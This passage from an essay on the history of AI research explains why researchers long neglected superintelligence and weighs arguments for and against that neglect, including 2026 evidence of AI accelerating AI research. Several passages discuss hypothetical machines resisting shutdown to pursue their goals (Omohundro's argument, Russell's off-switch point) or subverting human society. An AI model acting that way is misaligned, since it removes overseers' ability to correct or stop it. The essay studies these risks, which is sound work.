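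Researchers' opinions on how much priority AI safety research should get are the closest these surveys come to evidence that superintelligence got less study than it deserved. In 2016, nearly half of the researchers surveyed wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, and in 2023, 70% did. But AI safety is a broader subject than superintelligence, and it is easy to ask for more research without having to say what should be cut to pay for it. A researcher could also want the work done without wanting to do it.

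Some researchers surely thought superintelligence likely but too far off to be worth their time, and the distant dates in most of these surveys fit that attitude. But that attitude requires some confidence in the dates. The median forecast for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years closer between 2022 and 2023, and two wordings of nearly the same question in 2023 gave answers 69 years apart.

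## Explanations from reputation, funding and careers

If most computer scientists thought superintelligence possible, disbelief can't explain why so few of them studied it. The usual explanations are social. Researchers may have avoided the subject to protect their field's reputation, their funding or their own careers, or because they resented attacks on AI from outside. These are causal claims that the record can support or weaken. If they are right, researchers should have said less about superintelligence in the years when the pressure was greatest, and those under the most pressure should have said the least.

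### The AI winters

AI's founders, who led the field, promised machines that they could not deliver. Simon wrote in 1960 that machines would be capable of any work a man can do within twenty years. Minsky wrote in 1967 that within a generation "the problem of creating 'artificial intelligence' will be substantially solved". According to Moravec, John McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 to build a fully intelligent machine in a decade. Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, points out that Simon's prediction is less extreme in context, because Simon still expected people to have an economic advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment.

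Government sponsors lost patience with AI research and cut its funding. In 1966 an advisory committee reported that computers could not translate general scientific texts and would not do so soon, and the US government cancelled its funding for machine translation. In 1973 the applied mathematician James Lighthill criticised British AI research in a report for the government, which then ended its support for the field at all but two universities. DARPA, the American military's research agency, cut its AI spending at about the same time. This first "AI winter" was not equally severe everywhere. The AI researcher Nils Nilsson remembered the decade from 1975 as "boomtimes".

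Much of the money in that boom came from expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists to a narrow task. One configured customers' orders at the Digital Equipment Corporation and was saving the company about $40 million a year by 1986. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. But many expert systems were expensive to maintain and failed in situations their rules didn't cover. Companies began abandoning them in the late 1980s, and funding fell again.

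Some researchers had seen this coming. The phrase "AI winter" comes from a panel discussion in 1984, near the peak of the boom. Drew McDermott urged his colleagues there to prevent such a winter "by disciplining ourselves and educating the public". McDermott, who later replied to Chalmers in the symposium, had written in 1976 that AI had always been "on the border of respectability, and therefore on the border of crackpottery".

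Conitzer thinks AI researchers were cool towards Bostrom in 2016 largely because their field had twice acquired a bad reputation among other academics and lost funding. They learned to avoid, at all costs, anything that looked like unsubstantiated hype. Many people in machine learning no longer wanted others to think of them as "AI" researchers.

Conitzer also gives a technical reason for the retreat to narrower problems. These problems seemed to be holding AI back, and solving them was often useful in itself. Planning software, for example, helped to schedule the Hubble Space Telescope's observations. A researcher who worked on scheduling in 1990 may have wanted to avoid the embarrassments of the 1960s, or may have chosen the problem because she could solve it.

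If failed promises made researchers cautious, they should have stayed cautious after funding returned, and mostly they did. In one collection of published forecasts, Muehlhauser found only three forecasts of human-level AI made between 1971 and 1992. Two were by Moravec, and the other was by David Waltz, who later served on AAAI's panel. The collection is incomplete, since it leaves out Solomonoff's 1985 paper, perhaps because he gave dates only on the assumption that the software already existed. Its compilers also worked for the Singularity Institute, so they may have missed forecasts that circulated elsewhere. Still, three is very few for two decades that included a large commercial boom. McCarthy, whose laboratory had started with a ten-year goal, said in 1977 that success would take "five to 500 years", a range wide enough that it was unlikely to embarrass him.

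But the AI winters can't explain how the silence began. Good complained in 1965 that hardly anyone outside science fiction discussed ultraintelligent machines. That was eight years before Lighthill's report, in the middle of the field's most optimistic period up to then. Economists were also silent on the subject, although their field had not gone through a similar winter.

It is also not obvious why failed forecasts should stop anyone from studying the consequences of superintelligent machines. Wiener wrote an article about controlling machines without promising any. A cautious researcher in 1985 could have asked what would follow if anyone ever built a superintelligent machine, and given no date. Newspapers and sponsors might still have taken this as a promise, but other computer scientists seem less likely to have done so, since they were used to theorems about machines that nobody could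 build. The winters explain well why researchers stopped making predictions, but they explain less well why researchers didn't study the subject.

### Funding and the Serbelloni conference

Researchers who depend on sceptical sponsors have a reason not to tell those sponsors that the research might be dangerous. The best historical evidence on whether this mattered is Powell's archival study of the 1972 conference in Italy where Michie tried out his survey questions.

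Michie spent almost two years arranging the conference with the Rockefeller Foundation, which paid for it and hosted it at Villa Serbelloni, on Lake Como, from June 11 to 15. The ten men who took part included McCarthy, Cordell Green of Stanford, researchers from IBM, Xerox and Mitsubishi, and Lord Balfour of Burleigh, a banker whom Michie invited as a "lay assessor". Michie's wife, the psychologist Jean Hayes Michie, also attended. Michie insisted she was a "bona fide member", but the villa's director grouped her with the other wives, and Green left her out of his outline of the conference. The director thought the group badly needed anthropologists, political scientists and philosophers.

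Michie put superintelligence on the reading list by choosing Good's paper on the ultraintelligent machine. He also included a much more critical paper by the MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum on what computers were doing to society.

According to Green's outline, the group discussed the possibility that people would lose control of complex systems because they couldn't understand them. Networks might run cities in ways that conflicted with human values. Machines might help "political megalomaniacs", and there might be cut-throat international competition to build them. The group also thought of remedies, such as research on programs that understand other programs, and state monitoring of access to large databases. Its members couldn't agree on whether it would be good or bad for people to merge with intelligent machines.

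With one exception, the participants did very little about it afterward. In the conclusion they all signed, they acknowledged a wide range of "increasingly important social consequences" from computing and automation, but they said that machine intelligence needed more time to develop and didn't commit anyone to further work.

Powell calls the claim that 1972 was too early "disingenuous". The group had listed specific risks and filled in a questionnaire about when intelligent machines would arrive, so its members were willing to speculate. She thinks they postponed action because their funding was under threat and because their own political views about the future made waiting attractive.

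Her evidence about funding mostly concerns Michie. In April 1971 he described the conference entirely in terms of threats, such as unemployment, military dangers and damage to people's self-image. Green's 1972 outline lists roughly as many benefits as risks. Between those dates Michie had learned that Lighthill was about to recommend moving money away from research like his. In February 1972 he wrote that Lighthill should either "be for us" or "get with it". Michie was trying to save his laboratory, so he had an obvious reason to want the outline to include some benefits.

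The timing fits this explanation, though Powell claims only that Lighthill's report might have influenced Michie's priorities. Michie's later actions are harder to reconcile with fear for his funding. He asked for £4,000 for a two-year study of the social implications of machine intelligence. He tried to hold a second conference in Greece in 1974, then 1975, then 1976. He raised the subject at a workshop in Leningrad in 1977 and proposed that Edinburgh teach it to undergraduates. Balfour had warned him that there "seemed rather little support" for the study among the others. Michie probably had more to lose from Lighthill's report than any other participant, yet he kept pursuing the subject after the men from IBM, Xerox and Mitsubishi, who had nothing to fear from the report, had dropped it.

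The political part of Powell's argument fits McCarthy best. In the speech he prepared for the conference, McCarthy wrote that "with AI we will understand the consequences of alternate policies much better". If he believed that, waiting was a sincere policy and not an excuse. It was also risky, because machines might become dangerous before they started giving good advice. Michie's politics seem to have had the opposite effect. He was a lifelong socialist, and when his colleagues lost interest he turned to a historian and to the Labour politician Shirley Williams.

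The evidence for McCarthy's famous phrase, that it was "too early to speculate", is also weak. Powell takes it from a 2016 book by the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, citing the same page that Powell corrects for saying that McCarthy refused to attend. The archives do show that others had similar doubts. Balfour wrote that he was unsure the time was right for such an exercise. The questionnaires don't prove that anyone was insincere, because someone can guess when a machine will arrive and still honestly think it too early to plan for it.

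A lack of funding may have hindered work on the subject even if nobody was afraid of sponsors. Michie's conferences in Greece, for example, fell through partly because he couldn't raise the money.

A shortage of money does not reliably make researchers keep quiet either. Patrick Winston, who directed MIT's AI laboratory, told *Fortune* in 1982 that when funding was hard to get, "we found ourselves locked into ever-increasing exaggeration". Researchers who need grants have a reason to promise more, but perhaps not to warn that the resulting system might take over the world.

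By 2016 the threat to budgets was more direct. That February, at a meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, there was a call to spend 10% of the AI research budget on studying AI's effects on society. Conitzer thought that researchers whose funding was already tight might resent the people raising such concerns. He was probably right, but this could explain hostility only to people who wanted a share of the money, and for most of the previous half-century nobody had asked for any.

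### Science fiction and transhumanism

A scientist who wrote about superintelligence risked sounding like a novelist in 1965, and by the 1990s also like a transhumanist, someone who hopes to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing and death. Transhumanists discussed superintelligence on mailing lists such as the extropians' list and SL4. Of the 65 forecasts in the collection Muehlhauser examined, 18 came from one close-knit group of futurists who used these lists or kept in touch with people who did.

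In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, co-founded the Singularity Institute, which soon devoted itself to preventing an AI catastrophe. Academics could easily dismiss an organisation with that name and no university affiliation. Serious work could also become associated with unconventional groups. The UK Transhumanist Association organised Shane Legg's public talk on his doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, at Birkbeck College in London in October 2009, according to The Lecture List (2009).

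Academics may have avoided superhuman intelligence because transhumanists liked it, but transhumanists may also have taken it up because academics neglected it. Only the second explanation is possible for the earlier decades, since Good made his complaint 26 years before the extropians' list began. Science fiction is old enough to have put academics off throughout, but space travel was also a staple of science fiction, and universities still taught rocket engineering. The association with fiction probably does most harm to a subject that has few results of its own.

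The outsiders kept their distance too. Yudkowsky gave his reasons in Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013). MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the later name of the Singularity Institute. He said that civilisation didn't seem to be handling the problem and he didn't expect this to change, so the mission was to "just go do it" by finding people who could work on the theoretical problems, raising money for them and holding research workshops.

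Some people who took superintelligence seriously thought this was a mistake. In a 2009 blog post, quoted at length in the later forum post *2009 Shane Legg funding safe AGI*, Legg wrote that the institute seemed to trust only a centrally coordinated effort to design a provably correct system. He thought betting on one horse, "and a highly constrained horse at that", would almost certainly fail. He wanted the institute to act more like a venture capital firm by backing several teams and dropping those that made no progress, while developing general ideas about safety.

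As a result, a computer scientist who wanted to refute the institute's arguments in a good journal would have had trouble finding a comparable article to respond to. Brundage (2015), reviewing Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, wrote that earlier discussion of long-term AI risks had mostly been confined to conference papers, wide-ranging edited volumes and journalistic books.

Some AI safety researchers still avoid formal publication, for different reasons. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that writing papers takes too long for people who expect human-level AI soon. Avoiding formal publication sets them apart less than it once did, because machine-learning researchers have largely abandoned journals for preprints. In an online discussion called *The role of academia in AI safety*, one contributor argued that some safety projects suit universities well and others are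 a terrible fit.

The small number of academic papers partly reflects a choice made outside universities. This weakens the complaint of neglect, but only a little. Conferences can't accept papers that nobody submits, but the Singularity Institute had only a few researchers, while computer science departments had thousands, most of whom had never heard of the extropians.

### Careers

Reputation and funding matter to a young researcher mainly because they affect whether she can get a job. Many people have said that talking about human-level AI was bad for one's standing, and Heaven (2025) quotes several of them in *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time*, in MIT Technology Review. Legg, who had suggested the term "artificial general intelligence" to Ben Goertzel as a book title, said that talking about AGI in the early 2000s "put you on the lunatic fringe". Even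 after he co-founded DeepMind in 2010, he met "an astonishing amount of eye-rolling at conferences". Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, recalled that AGI used to be a dirty word. Katja Grace had thought of superintelligence as something "you definitely shouldn't mention if you want to be taken seriously in public".

Legg told TIME that he used to bring up AGI and its risks to see how people would react, because many found the subject "completely bonkers". He thought it was important for someone to be comfortable thinking beyond the current state of the art.

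People who founded successful companies have some reason to remember that everyone laughed at them. Andrew Ng's account is more useful because he was among those who dismissed the idea. Ng, who founded the research group Google Brain and served on AAAI's panel in 2008 and 2009, told MIT Technology Review that he had thought it loony. His account confirms that the scorn was real and shows that some of it was sincere. Researchers who really thought the idea was loony didn't need a career reason to avoid it.

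Legg's own career does not fit his testimony as well as one might expect. USI's *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), a notice from the Swiss university in Lugano, announces that he would defend his thesis on June 17, 2008, before a committee of five professors. Two of them, Hutter and Schmidhuber, had supervised the thesis, so he had supporters on the committee, but nobody made him remove "super intelligence" from the title. He then won a postdoctoral grant from the Swiss National Science Foundation, the country's main public funder of research, according to *Machine super intelligence, 31st October* (2009), an announcement of his London talk that also mentions a $10,000 prize in the Singularity Institute's name. Hutter was by then a professor at the Australian National University.

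A researcher could therefore earn a doctorate, a public grant and a university post with work on superintelligence. Legg and Hutter had an advantage, however, because their work was mathematics, and an examiner can check a proof without believing that the machine will ever be built. A student writing about how to control such a machine would have had a harder time. Researchers who considered the subject but chose another field, such as computer vision, are also missing from this record because they left no thesis on superintelligence.

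Legg soon left academia to co-found DeepMind. In *From academia to industry*, he says that he and his partners created the company to build agents with general intelligence, a goal they could pursue with private money. His departure therefore isn't good evidence that universities drove him out.

Tenure is a better test of whether fear for their careers kept researchers silent, because a professor with tenure can't easily lose her job for holding strange opinions. If fear had kept them silent, many should have spoken up once they were secure. A few did, and the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander compiled a list of such people in *AI Researchers On AI Risk* (2015) to counter news stories that kept quoting the same sceptics. He included only full professors at good universities and very well-respected scientists in industry. Because he left everyone else out on purpose, the list can't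 show that junior researchers were quieter, as they would have been if only eminent people could speak safely.

Hundreds of senior AI researchers had secure jobs between 1975 and 2000, but hardly any of them made superintelligence a research topic. Tenured professors still need grants, and they may not want to give a student a thesis topic that could make it harder for the student to find a job. Even so, spending a few months on a single paper would have risked very little.

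A lack of rewards explains the neglect of superintelligence better than fear of punishment does. Conitzer writes that most research at the major AI conferences consists of technical progress, such as a better algorithm for an established problem, because this is where researchers believe they can make useful progress and win their peers' respect. A researcher with an idea about superintelligence would first have had to persuade referees that it was research at all, while one with an idea for a faster algorithm knows where to send it and how referees will judge it.

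### Did the field close ranks?

Stuart Russell suggests a less calculating motive. In 2016, AI100 stated that a race of superhuman robots was probably impossible. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), Russell compares this to leading cancer biologists announcing that they had always known there would never be a cure. He suspects the main reason was tribalism, "the instinct to circle the wagons" against what researchers saw as attacks on AI.

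The timing supports him. Bostrom's book came out in 2014, and Elon Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking issued public warnings. AI100 and Etzioni then reassured the public in the same month of 2016. Etzioni compared worried people to the weavers who threw their shoes into mechanical looms. AAAI's panel had also recommended reassurance in 2009, when public anxiety was rising.

AI researchers had reacted to critics in a similar way before. In a 1965 report, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that the methods of the day would not lead to general intelligence. Muehlhauser later found the report largely correct, but AI researchers had rarely replied to it, and when they did they often misrepresented it. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum accused his colleagues of failing to question their effect on humanity. Michie answered that scientists who believed in reason would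 "react against Weizenbaum's demagogy". Dreyfus thought AI would fail and Weizenbaum worried about what it would do to people, yet both got a hostile reception. We would expect this if researchers were defending the field rather than a particular view about how far machines could go.

But many critics had arguments, which Russell himself describes. Ng thought that worrying about superintelligence was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who directed AI research at Facebook, argued that machines will have no instinct for self-preservation unless people build one in. The roboticist Rodney Brooks doubted that a program could be clever enough to subvert human society without understanding that it was causing problems for people.

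Russell answers all of these arguments. He replies to Ng that if astronomers found an asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work. He replies to LeCun with the same point Omohundro makes, that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to stay switched on. He also thinks a machine could understand that it was causing problems for people and carry on because avoiding them was not part of its goal. These replies are strong, but the people he is answering may still have made their arguments in good faith.

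Loyalty to AI research is a harder explanation for Russell to apply to two of his other opponents, who aren't AI researchers. Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, argued that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept because intelligence has many dimensions. Russell replies that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memories than people, but that this has done little to help them. The psychologist Steven Pinker thought that advanced societies' culture of safety would deal with the risks. Kelly and Pinker reached the same conclusion as AI researchers, so loyalty to the field isn't needed to explain it.

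The belief that superhuman machines are impossible was not simply a reaction to Bostrom and Musk. In 2006, eight years before Bostrom's book, much of the Dartmouth audience voted that machines would "never" simulate human intelligence. Russell may still be right that no group of serious AI researchers had publicly made any such claim before 2016.

Some researchers also changed their minds when the evidence changed, which people who hold a view out of loyalty seldom do. Aaronson wrote that deep learning and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, had worked far better than anyone could have been sure of a decade earlier. He added that many of the AI researchers whose expertise he trusted most had moved towards "maybe we should start worrying".

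Russell's explanation is convincing for AI100's sentence, which had no argument behind it, and for some of the mockery, but much less so for researchers who gave reasons. It also can't account for most of the neglect, because people become defensive in response to criticism. Between Weizenbaum's book and the late 2000s, few outsiders warned about superintelligence loudly enough for computer scientists to notice, yet the field was just as quiet about the subject.

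### Silence in the well-funded years

These explanations are hard to separate because they reinforce each other. The AI winters made researchers afraid of hype, and transhumanists made superintelligence look like hype. Sponsors and hiring committees then made that bad reputation a threat to researchers' funding and careers. Rejected grant applications and old referees' reports would show how often researchers actually lost grants or jobs this way, but historians have rarely gone to the archives, and Powell's study of a single conference is one of the few exceptions.

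AI's early years help narrow down the causes of this neglect. From 1956 to the late 1960s, the field was well funded and confident, and had not yet been through an AI winter. Minsky and Good wrote freely about machines that would surpass people, and their careers didn't suffer for it. Yet few others joined them, and the vast majority of AI publications from those years don't mention how soon human-level machines might arrive. Of all the social explanations, only the association with science fiction could have applied then, and it seems too weak to have silenced people who were happy to promise a thinking machine within twenty years.

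The neglect of superintelligence during the 1980s boom is easier to explain. Researchers remembered the first AI winter, as McDermott's panel shows, and they were busy. Companies paid for expert systems that could configure computers or diagnose faults. This work gave AI researchers a reason to leave superintelligence for later, even if they didn't fear their sponsors' reaction.

The history of neural networks, which learn by adjusting the connections between simple units, shows how much a bad reputation alone can hold back research. In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that simple versions of these networks had severe limits, and funding for them soon fell to almost nothing. Most AI researchers dismissed the approach for much of the next four decades. A few people kept working on it, though their careers suffered somewhat, and their work became deep learning. Like the few people who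 studied superintelligence, they had low status and little money, but unlike them, they could test their ideas by training small networks.

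## The argument that the neglect was justified

Some computer scientists think the field was right to work on things other than superintelligence, because nobody could experiment with one. A researcher who believed in neural networks in 1985, by contrast, could train a small one and see what it did. Whether superintelligence deserved more study than it got depends on what people could have known at the time, so AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 2026 doesn't show that anyone made a bad decision in 1990.

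### Nothing to study

According to Conitzer, AI researchers in 2016 generally felt, from experience, that AI still lacked quite a few of the components needed for anything like Bostrom's superintelligence. They had once regarded beating the world chess champion as a great test of AI, but the program that finally did it used special-purpose techniques that didn't carry over to many other problems and were largely ineffective even on Go. Each success like this suggested that the hard problems lay elsewhere.

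Conitzer himself wrote that this pattern had begun to break. Researchers had previously used separate techniques for speech and images, but by 2016 deep learning had led to surprising progress in both, as well as in Atari games and Go. The belief that the hard problems must lie elsewhere had more support just after Deep Blue than when he described it.

He also thought no one could accurately predict AI's progress to the end of the century. The same number of years ago, Turing had not yet published the 1936 paper that laid the theoretical foundation of computer science. By this reasoning, someone in the early 1930s who wanted to prevent computer viruses would first have had to invent the computer.

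This is a good argument against research that depends on the details of a machine. A method for making the expert systems of 1985 safe would be of little use now, because today's models don't follow rules that people wrote by hand. But some research assumes only that a machine is very capable or that it pursues a goal, and that research goes out of date less easily. Theorists developed interactive proofs, AIXI and the Gödel machine without a superintelligence to experiment on.

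Some later results could also have come much earlier. The off-switch calculation in Russell's textbook needs only expected values, which von Neumann was using in the 1940s. Omohundro's argument that a machine will protect itself to achieve its goal needs no mathematics in its basic form, and Good came close to it in 1970 when he wrote that a machine could recommend its own operators. The proof techniques that inspired AI debate existed by 1990, 28 years before Irving and colleagues applied them to supervising AI. Researchers could have tested debate without AI by having two physicists argue before a judge who knew no physics.

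The value of these results is harder to judge. A paper on AI debate published in 1992 would have had no system to apply it to for decades. Once theorists took up the subject, they found and repaired several weaknesses in about eight years, so perhaps little was lost by waiting. But they might not have eight years next time, and nobody in 1992 could have known how many years they would have.

### Overpopulation on Mars

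Andrew Ng's comparison with Mars is the best-known argument that it was too early to worry. In an interview published as Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he imagined a future in which people had colonised Mars and were dying of pollution. That would be a pressing issue, he said, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now". He said evil AI might be hundreds or even thousands of years away, and he didn't know how to work on it productively. *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016), published a year later, quotes only the one-line version of the comparison, without this reasoning.

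Ng claimed that the danger was remote and that nobody could yet do anything useful about it. He had some evidence for the first claim. Translation programs had been trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, yet they translated much worse than people who had read a fraction of that amount. He inferred that people learn in a very different way and that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms.

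Expecting new algorithms was reasonable, but they don't have to take centuries to develop. In 2017 researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and tested it on translation.

Russell argued that when to start work on a danger depends on how long preparation will take as well as when the danger will arrive. He gave the example of an asteroid due in 2069. If preparation takes one year, people can wait until 2068, but if it takes 50, they should have started in 2019. Nobody can say in advance how long it will take, so he would start at once.

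This wouldn't persuade someone who was sure that superintelligence was 500 years away, since even a century of preparation could then wait. But Ng said "I don't know", and his colleagues' forecasts were much earlier than his. The researchers AI Impacts surveyed in 2016 gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2061. If they were right and preparation takes more than 45 years, it was already late in 2016.

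The asteroid analogy is less helpful against Ng's other claim. Astronomers can measure an asteroid's path, and engineers know that they have to push it off course, but Ng doubted that anyone knew what the equivalent step was for AI. Russell proposes that researchers stop building machines that pursue a fixed objective, because people can't specify the objective completely and correctly. Researchers could have worked on this idea in 2015, whether or not it is the right solution.

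Russell also thinks the Mars comparison is wrong. Nobody is trying to move billions of people there, whereas companies and governments were already spending heavily on more capable AI. He compares this effort to planning to move the human race to Mars without considering what people will breathe when they arrive.

### Does "smarter than humans" mean anything?

Other critics think superintelligence is too confused an idea to study. Kevin Kelly makes this case in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, on his blog The Technium. He argues that intelligence is not a single quantity, because animals as different as parrots, octopuses and gorillas are good at different things and can't be ranked by it. A squirrel, for example, can remember where it left several thousand acorns, which no person could do.

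Kelly is probably right about the animals, but Bostrom's definition doesn't need a single scale. If one athlete runs faster, jumps higher and throws further than another, we can say who is better without a formula for combining the results. A machine could be superintelligent in the same way, by outperforming people in nearly every field. Russell thinks the argument requires less than this. Even if chimpanzees' better short-term memory makes it meaningless to call people smarter than them, they survive only because people allow it.

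Kelly also argues that no design can be best at everything. Machines as a group can run faster, lift more and cut better than people, but no single machine beats an average person at everything that person does. This trade-off is real in engineering, but a superintelligence only has to beat people, who face trade-offs too. It could also use specialised programs, just as people use calculators. The general-purpose models of 2026 can both write software and prove theorems, which suggests that the trade-off isn't severe, though their trouble with the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles shows that their abilities are still uneven.

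The machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence made a more technical objection in his review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, arguing that human abilities may depend on human limitations. He supposed that a brain performs 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second but can communicate only about 100 bits a second, a ratio of 10<sup>13</sup>. For an ordinary computer with a good internet connection, the ratio is about 10. Because people can communicate so little of what they think, they spend a great deal of effort working out what others mean, and emotional intelligence may be a result. A machine that could share its thoughts freely might never develop emotional intelligence, and so might never outperform people at everything.

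Machines might have poor emotional intelligence, but that would only stop them from meeting the strictest definition of superhuman intelligence. They could still be better than any person at science and strategy.

Lawrence also argued that uncertainty limits what any intelligence can predict. Errors build up the further ahead one looks, and reducing them can take exponentially more computing, so speed alone soon adds little. He compared this to using machine tools to make more precise machine tools, which has taken precision far beyond what human hands can achieve but has never made it infinite. Lawrence agreed with Bostrom that the limit of intelligence is probably a long way above us. His argument is therefore a much weaker reason to ignore superhuman machines than to doubt that godlike ones are possible.

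He also doubted that a superintelligence would ruin us by pursuing one simple goal, because human goals are complex and often conflict, and a machine with cruder goals would be less intelligent than we are. Russell answers this kind of argument by saying that ability and goals are separate. Making a self-driving car a better driver won't make it refuse to go to addresses divisible by 17.

### Would self-improvement speed up?

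In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) accepts for the sake of argument much that Kelly and Ng dispute, including that general intelligence is a sensible concept and that machines may approach the human level. He doubts only that self-improving machines would then rapidly surpass that level by a wide margin. The claim he doubts requires extreme growth. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times greater by 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18.

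Rapid growth often stops. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. A famous model published in 1960 implied that it would be infinite by 2026, but it is now a little over eight billion.

Thorstad finds almost no evidence in Chalmers's article for sustained growth. Chalmers supported his proportionality thesis by comparing Turing with an average person. He wrote that a fairly small difference in ability was enough for Turing to design a computer when an average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single example from the beginning of computing, when the easiest discoveries had yet to be made. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but unable to design a computer. Both replies seem right to me, and they leave the thesis with very little support.

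He adds that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. That is a good rule for deciding what to believe, but a poor one for deciding what to study, because research produces the evidence. Chalmers asked for a hundred researchers while assuming only a 1% chance of a singularity.

Thorstad expects a slowdown mainly because good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s every billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than 40 approved drugs, but by the 2000s it produced less than one. In computing, the productivity of semiconductor research fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014.

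Yet the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling throughout that period, because companies spent so much more on research. Believers in an intelligence explosion expect AI to increase research effort by a similar amount at lower cost, since a company can copy an AI researcher. Thorstad is right that hiring AI doesn't make the remaining problems any easier. But progress depends on whether research effort grows faster than the difficulty, which falling productivity alone doesn't show.

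Bottlenecks are another reason for doubt. If nine-tenths of a process runs *s* times faster and the rest doesn't change, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

1 / (0.1 + 0.9/*s*).

When *s* is 10, this is about 5.3, and it stays below 10 however large *s* becomes. Kelly makes a similar point about science when he mocks "thinkism", the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. He argues that nobody will cure cancer just by thinking about the existing literature, because the necessary experiments take time.

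This is a strong objection to infinite growth, but a tenfold speed-up would still be enormous. It would fit the progress from AlphaGo's victory in 2016 to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis into about a year.

Thorstad also points to physical limits. The transistors in the best circuits are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and new factories cost billions of dollars. These limits help justify the neglect only if they are close to the human level of intelligence. Kelly asks why human intelligence couldn't already be the maximum. Russell asks what evidence there could be that no possible arrangement of atoms outperforms the human brain. The burden of proof seems to be on Kelly, because evolution was limited to brains that were small enough to be born and could run on food.

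Thorstad's last reason is that exponential increases in computing power have produced only steady gains in performance. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather forecasting, each further improvement has required several times as much computing power as the one before. The number of transistors in the best circuits grew 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

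But this depends on how one measures performance. Chess ratings are logarithmic: a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten points for every one the opponent scores, and a player rated 800 points above should score about a hundred. A steady rise in rating therefore means an exponential rise in this ratio against a fixed opponent. Thorstad invites his opponents to suggest a measure of intelligence that grows exponentially. One candidate is the length of the software tasks that AI can complete, which has grown roughly exponentially so far, though it covers only one kind of work.

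### What happened when AI began to help

Thorstad could not test his reasons directly in 2024, but by 2026 AI was doing enough AI research to provide some evidence. The evaluation group METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, from August to October, investigating whether AI was speeding up the company's work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the group's conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

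METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under different analysis choices, and is 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, which would mean that AI made progress about 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9).

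This is some evidence against Thorstad, since progress sped up even though researchers had presumably used up many of the easy ideas. METR also saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration in the next year. But an intelligence explosion requires acceleration to continue through many generations of machines, and METR measured about one year at one company, mainly on tasks with clear answers.

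A bottleneck may also be hidden in the figures. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula in which progress depends on research labour *L* and on the computing power *C* available for experiments:

progress ∝ *L*<sup>0.55</sup> × *C*<sup>0.45</sup>.

If AI doubles the labour and computing power stays the same, progress is about 1.46 times as fast. If the company also doubles its computing power, progress is twice as fast. Tadepalli argues that a company with more productive researchers would have a strong reason to buy them more computing power. Allowing for this reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. METR had ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, which is a different quantity.

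The formula is more favourable to believers than Thorstad's example, because it sets no limit on how much extra labour can speed up progress. By this formula, a hundred times as much labour with the same computing power would make progress almost 13 times as fast, and adding more labour would speed it up further. Nobody yet knows which of the two better describes AI research.

Anthropic's figures fit Thorstad's warning that inputs can grow much faster than results. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer added eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but said this almost certainly overstated the real gain in productivity. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, cites estimates of how much AI speeds up coding that range from 1.04 times, in a METR study that METR thought was biased downward, to 4 times, in a survey of Anthropic's staff.

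METR's report surprised that group, whose most aggressive forecast, made less than three months earlier, had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that all the forecasters now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. However, *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) argues that automated research is not sufficient for superintelligence.

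### Newport's Tyrannosaurus

Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, thinks the discussion is premature even now. In September, Newport (2026) wrote in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that nobody knows how to create superintelligent machines or whether they are possible. If they are, he thinks they are many technical innovations away, and that scaling up language models won't be nearly enough. He calls self-improvement a "trope" that futurists have peddled since Good's paper, and says it lets people discuss science fiction without engaging with the technical details.

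Newport had explained his frustration in an earlier essay, *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, which imagines someone lecturing a bioethics conference on how to build fences for a cloned Tyrannosaurus. The audience would demand to know why the speaker thought anyone could clone one. Newport wants people who warn about superintelligence to first explain why they think anyone could build it.

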